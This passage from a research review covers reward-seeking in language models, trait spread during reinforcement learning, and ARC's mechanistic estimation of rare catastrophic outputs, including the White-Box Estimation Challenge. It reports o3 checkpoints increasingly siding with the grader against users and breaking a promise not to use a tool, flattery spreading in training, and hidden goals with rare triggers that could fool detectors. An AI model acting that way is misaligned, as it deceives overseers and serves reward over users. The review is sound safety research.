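The fitted similarities are less even, with strengths of 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond. Starting from zero, the formula then attributes about 67% of a red cross's value to its shape but 56% of a red diamond's value to its colour, consistent with the agents' preferences.

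The model's average loss across all the agents, which measures how far its predicted choice frequencies are from the real ones, was 0.151. Guessing that every outcome was equally likely gave 0.368, and no model that adds up values feature by feature could have got below 0.125. A version that used only the last goal gave 0.204, so history clearly matters. But a version that ignored the order of the stages gave 0.153, almost as good as the full model, so order explains little of the overall variation, even though it has a large effect on some agents.

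Each agent was trained with only one seed, so the study did not directly measure how much the seed affects preferences. The results do limit how large that effect could have been on average. The model's only input is an agent's training history, and its loss rose only to 0.153 on histories it had not been fitted to. No model with only this input could have done so well if preferences had varied widely with the seed. The seed may still matter for particular pairs of objects.

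A linear learner's success does not show that the agents' networks were lazy. Brown and Young chose colours and shapes as the features by hand, and fitted the similarities to behaviour instead of deriving them from the architecture or its width. A proponent of the kernel view could try to derive them by computing the untrained network's tangent kernel on pictures of the objects and comparing it with the fitted table. If the two disagreed but networks of different widths all produced the same table, that would favour a limit with feature learning. The experiments covered just one small architecture, one training algorithm and at most two training stages, whereas a language model goes through many stages.

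### Models that work for the grader

Language models can acquire the goal of doing whatever is rewarded by the grader, the automatic process that scores their answers, and changing the training data may not expose this goal. Moving the coin separates the two goals in CoinRun, but a reward-seeking model will also go for the coin once the coin earns reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model is indistinguishable from an aligned one.

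Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes. They fine-tune one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals that teach it that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy learns the reverse. The more each copy's code follows what that copy believes the grader prefers, the more reward-seeking the model is. The documents need to give the grader and users opposing preferences because, when they covered only one party, models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

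To test the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, but the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of the four coding evaluations.

They then applied it to four stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and fictional EU laws. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which suggests that it had not simply become more responsive to documents about authorities. This shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main evaluations, and the results were mixed in the other two.

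In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model could look more honest than the early one or far less honest, depending on what it believed about its grader. If the model believed that an honesty test was graded for honesty, the test would show only the higher score.

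All four stages come from a single run, so these results don't show whether a second run of o3 would have developed the same tendency. The tendency does not seem to arise in every run of this type. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, on a different model with different training, so it limits how far the o3 result generalizes but does not contradict it.

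### Which traits spread during reinforcement learning

In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, which suggests one reason why training runs might differ in this respect. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more diversity it needs to become dominant. This threshold is roughly a straight line when initial frequency and diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

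The rich-get-richer calculation gives a simple rule with the same shape. Suppose each of M environments has its own trick that earns full reward, and thinking about the grader earns full reward in all of them. Training reinforces each trick in one environment but reinforces thinking about the grader in every one, so the general strategy wins if

M × (its initial probability) > (initial probability of each trick)

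If the model tries the right trick 1% of the time and thinks about the grader 0.01% of the time, the general strategy needs more than 100 environments. The rule assumes that learning transfers perfectly between environments, so it favours the general strategy too much.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, aims to replace such arguments with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers could address the cause of a bad trait and not just its symptoms. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

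Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, work with a closely related idea, the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an answer shows some trait, such as flattery, and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

change in how common the trait is = covariance of ω and s

Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.1 on average and of the others by 0.9. The covariance between flattery and the multiplier is 0.5 × 1.1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 55%. This can happen even if the reward isn't based on flattery, as long as training tends to reinforce flattering answers. A trait that no answer shows cannot spread this way, no matter how high its reward would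 be.

In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run, and only correct answers earned reward. They then measured how far a wrong suggestion swayed the model. The equation closely tracked the changes in this measure over 100 updates, including for individual seeds. The seeds did not always agree with each other. When the suggestions were right half of the time, one of the three runs differed from the other two.

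However, the equation is an identity, so it holds for any training process. Computing ω requires the model from both before and after the step, so the equation can only account for a change that has already happened. To predict the change, we need to know how reinforcing some answers will alter the probability of others. For a small step, we can calculate this from the tangent kernel. A constant kernel would let us predict later steps too, but only if we also knew which answers the model would sample.

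## Rare inputs and guarantees about averages

A harmful goal may affect only one in a million of a model's answers, for instance because the model acts on the goal only when it could succeed. Such a goal barely changes any average. Most theorems about infinite width bound averages, so a network can satisfy those bounds and still pursue the goal.

Suppose two models always output +1 or −1 and disagree on one input in a million. The squared difference on that input is 4, so the mean squared difference is 0.000004. Suppose also that a theorem guarantees that a network of width N has a mean squared error of at most 1/N relative to its infinite-width limit. At N = 10,000, this allows an error of 0.0001, which is 25 times the difference between the two models, so even if we knew the limit perfectly, we couldn't tell which of the two the network resembles. The guarantee would rule out a disagreement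 this rare only at widths above 250,000, and a disagreement on one input in a billion only above 250 million.

A model that answers a billion requests would receive a one-in-a-million input about a thousand times. Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem covers every input at once, but it doesn't show that training finds the network it describes.

Testing has similar limits. To be 95% confident that a model fails on fewer than one input in a million, we need about three million random tests without a failure. This also assumes that the model behaves in these tests as it would in deployment.

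### Analysing one network instead of predicting its training

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, uses width to study how the output of one network with fixed weights varies over random inputs. The Gaussian-process limit instead describes how the output at a fixed input varies over random networks. ARC's approach requires the network's weights but no theory of training.

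ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how this could help prevent a catastrophe. Developers build a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 for any other, so its average output is the probability of catastrophe. They then search for kinds of input that raise this probability, while training the model to lower it. This approach has two weaknesses. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, and random samples give almost no information about a very small probability. ARC wants to use the network's structure to address the second weakness.

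Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. We would need about 10¹⁸ samples to observe a catastrophe directly, but we can estimate the three probabilities separately with about 3 million samples in total and multiply them. That is a rough minimum, since each condition has a 37% chance of never appearing in a million samples. With 100 million samples for each condition, we would know each probability to within about 10%.

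All of this depends on the three conditions being independent. If a single hidden trigger makes them all hold at once, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. A model with a harmful goal might well have such a trigger, because pursuing the goal could require all three conditions together. The estimator therefore has to derive independence from the weights instead of assuming it.

### The matching sampling principle

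ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that understanding a network's structure is always at least as useful as sampling from it. If we estimate a network's average output by running it on 1/ε² random inputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator that does at least as well in about the same time, without inferring anything from random samples. The estimator receives the weights and an explanation of the network's structure. This explanation can be about as long as the weights and need not make sense to a person.

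ARC calls such an estimator mechanistic, though it has no formal definition of the term. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs the estimator checks. Sampling would give an estimated average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would add only the contribution of those 100 inputs to its estimate of 0, because it has no structural evidence that the others behave the same way.

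In another of ARC's examples, a circuit takes 100 bits but uses only the first ten, and it outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. A sampler needs about 10,000 samples to distinguish this from 50%. If the ten relevant bits are known, an estimator can check all 1,024 combinations instead.

An explanation could also succeed trivially by stating the answer. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input, called the context, and requires the estimator to do well on average over random contexts, so the guarantee is still about average performance.

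Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough to estimate the probability of rare catastrophes. If the detector outputs 1 with a small probability p, the variance of its output is about p, so the typical sampling error is ε√p. With p = 10⁻¹⁸ and three million samples, this error is more than half a million times p. An estimator could satisfy the principle and still be wrong by that much. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better on highly structured ones, such as trained networks, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

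ARC reports solving some special cases, such as estimating the volume of the region where several random half-spaces overlap. In its general form, the conjecture implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

### Following a distribution through the layers

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) develops such an estimator for fully connected networks with random weights. Each input is a list of independent, normally distributed numbers. The estimator calculates an approximate distribution of the activations at each layer instead of running the network on particular inputs.

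Each neuron in the first layer receives a weighted sum of normal numbers, so its total is exactly normal. The ReLU cuts off the negative values, so its outputs are no longer normal. A neuron in the next layer adds up many of these outputs, so its total is only approximately normal.

Cumulants describe the remaining difference. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of a single number is the average cubed deviation from its mean, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. Groups of neurons also have joint cumulants. All cumulants of third or higher order are zero for a normal distribution.

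The method, called cumulant propagation, repeats two steps. First it passes the cumulants through a layer's weights, which is exact because this step is linear. Then it estimates how the activation function changes them, using a series of polynomials suited to nearly normal inputs. This second step introduces error because the method can use only finitely many terms of the series.

If a neuron's total has mean 1 and variance 1 and is exactly normal, the average output of the ReLU is 1.083. If the third cumulant is instead 0.3, the leading correction is −0.012, which lowers the estimate to 1.071. The correction is negative because the long tail is on the right, so fewer values fall far below zero, where the ReLU would raise them to zero.

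Terms in which the same neuron appears more than once need special care, because a neuron's own variance does not shrink as the network widens. The covariance between two different neurons, by contrast, is typically about 1/√N, so its higher powers quickly become negligible in a wide network. When Wu and colleagues left out their adjustments for repeated neurons, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

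They prove that for a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, the estimator reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order

N/ε²

provided that ε² is at most of order 1/N² and does not shrink faster than every power of 1/N. Sampling needs time of order N²/ε², since a single run of the network takes about N² multiplications per layer. The advantage therefore grows in proportion to the width, but the constants depend on the depth. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with L hidden layers, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/N)ᴷ. For K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply this bound by 8, and doubling the width would divide it by 8.

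The experiments covered ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the right answers. At width 256, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations; in running time, the method often does worse than sampling because its code is not optimized for hardware.

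The results on rare events are more relevant to hidden goals. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. Using about as much compute as 5,700 samples would take, their method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling that many inputs directly would usually produce no such event.

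Developers could also train a model against such an estimate, because it changes smoothly with the weights. This could help with rare disasters, which ordinary training may never sample, so the model may never learn to avoid them. In a first attempt, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent, possibly because the guarantees don't cover partly trained weights.

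### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

To improve the method for deep networks, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026. Entrants receive the weights of a random ReLU network and have to estimate the average output of each neuron in its last layer within a fixed computing budget. Any method is allowed, including sampling. The network's shape changed from round to round, and so did the methods that did well:

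| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | The best entries appeared to combine third-order cumulants with trained networks |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | The best entries mostly used variants of sampling |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | An entry using cumulants was about tenth in September, far ahead of plain sampling |

*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. In these networks, an error in the estimated means stays the same size from layer to layer, so new errors accumulate. Neurons close to the ReLU's threshold also tend to cross it together, and a method that treats each neuron separately cannot represent this.

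In an update to the census, jamesrahenry (2026) describes a more accurate entry that compressed the fourth-order cumulants into a few numbers per layer. At 32 layers, its error was 77% lower than the third-order method's, but still about eight times that of the best structured sampling on the same networks.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that the organizers made the networks wider and shallower to help methods based on cumulants. In *Everything we tried*, the participant 504aldo then reported beating plain sampling about 200-fold with third-order cumulants and a simplified fourth-order correction. The correction used constants fitted to sample networks, so the method was partly empirical. ARC's original third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget.

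Submissions closed on 17 October. The contest has so far confirmed that cumulants can work very well in wide networks of moderate depth, and that depth is a serious obstacle even before training begins. ARC still expects cumulants to beat structured sampling eventually, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026). As a network gets deeper, its activations vary mostly along fewer directions, and ARC is exploring whether to devote more computation to those directions.

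### From random weights to trained ones

None of these networks had learned anything, so none had a goal to find. Wu and colleagues' theorem also bounds the error only on average over random weights. So at most 1% of random networks can have a squared error more than 100 times the average. But training does not draw weights at random, and a trained network could easily have an error that large.

Training can also make high-order cumulants matter most. Suppose four neurons each output +1 or −1 with equal probability, and any three of them are independent, but the product of all four is always +1. Their cumulants up to third order are the same as for four independent neurons. An estimator that ignores higher-order cumulants would give a 50% probability that the product is −1, when the true probability is zero. If the product were always −1, the estimator would still give 50%, when the true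 probability would be 100%.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the task to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step would update the estimator after each step of training. ARC suggests giving the estimator "advice" about which high-order cumulants have become important. The advice might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. Wu and colleagues similarly propose splitting the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random remainder.

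In a stronger version of the matching sampling principle, a second algorithm tracks training and builds the explanation along the way, taking about as long as the training itself. This would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe. By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. Those networks have fixed features, so even a full solution for them would not cover feature learning.

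The method also needs a mathematical description of the input distribution. CoinRun might eventually provide one, since a program generates its levels, and we could then estimate how often a trained agent runs past a moved coin. Nobody has a comparable description of what people might type into a language model. Even if we had one, the estimate would be a probability under that distribution, and a situation that is rare there could be common after deployment.

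Scale-aware interpretability, a research agenda from February 2026, aims for bounds that hold in the worst case. It draws on renormalization, a technique from physics for describing a system at a coarser scale while keeping track of which fine details still matter. Suppose a researcher ignores 10,000 small contributions to an output, each at most 0.001 in size. If their signs are random, they add up to about 0.1, but an unusual input that gives them all the same sign could bring the total to 10. For a worst-case bound, the researcher would have to prove that no input can do this or include the full 10 in the error. The agenda proposes ways to develop such bounds but does not prove one for a trained language model.
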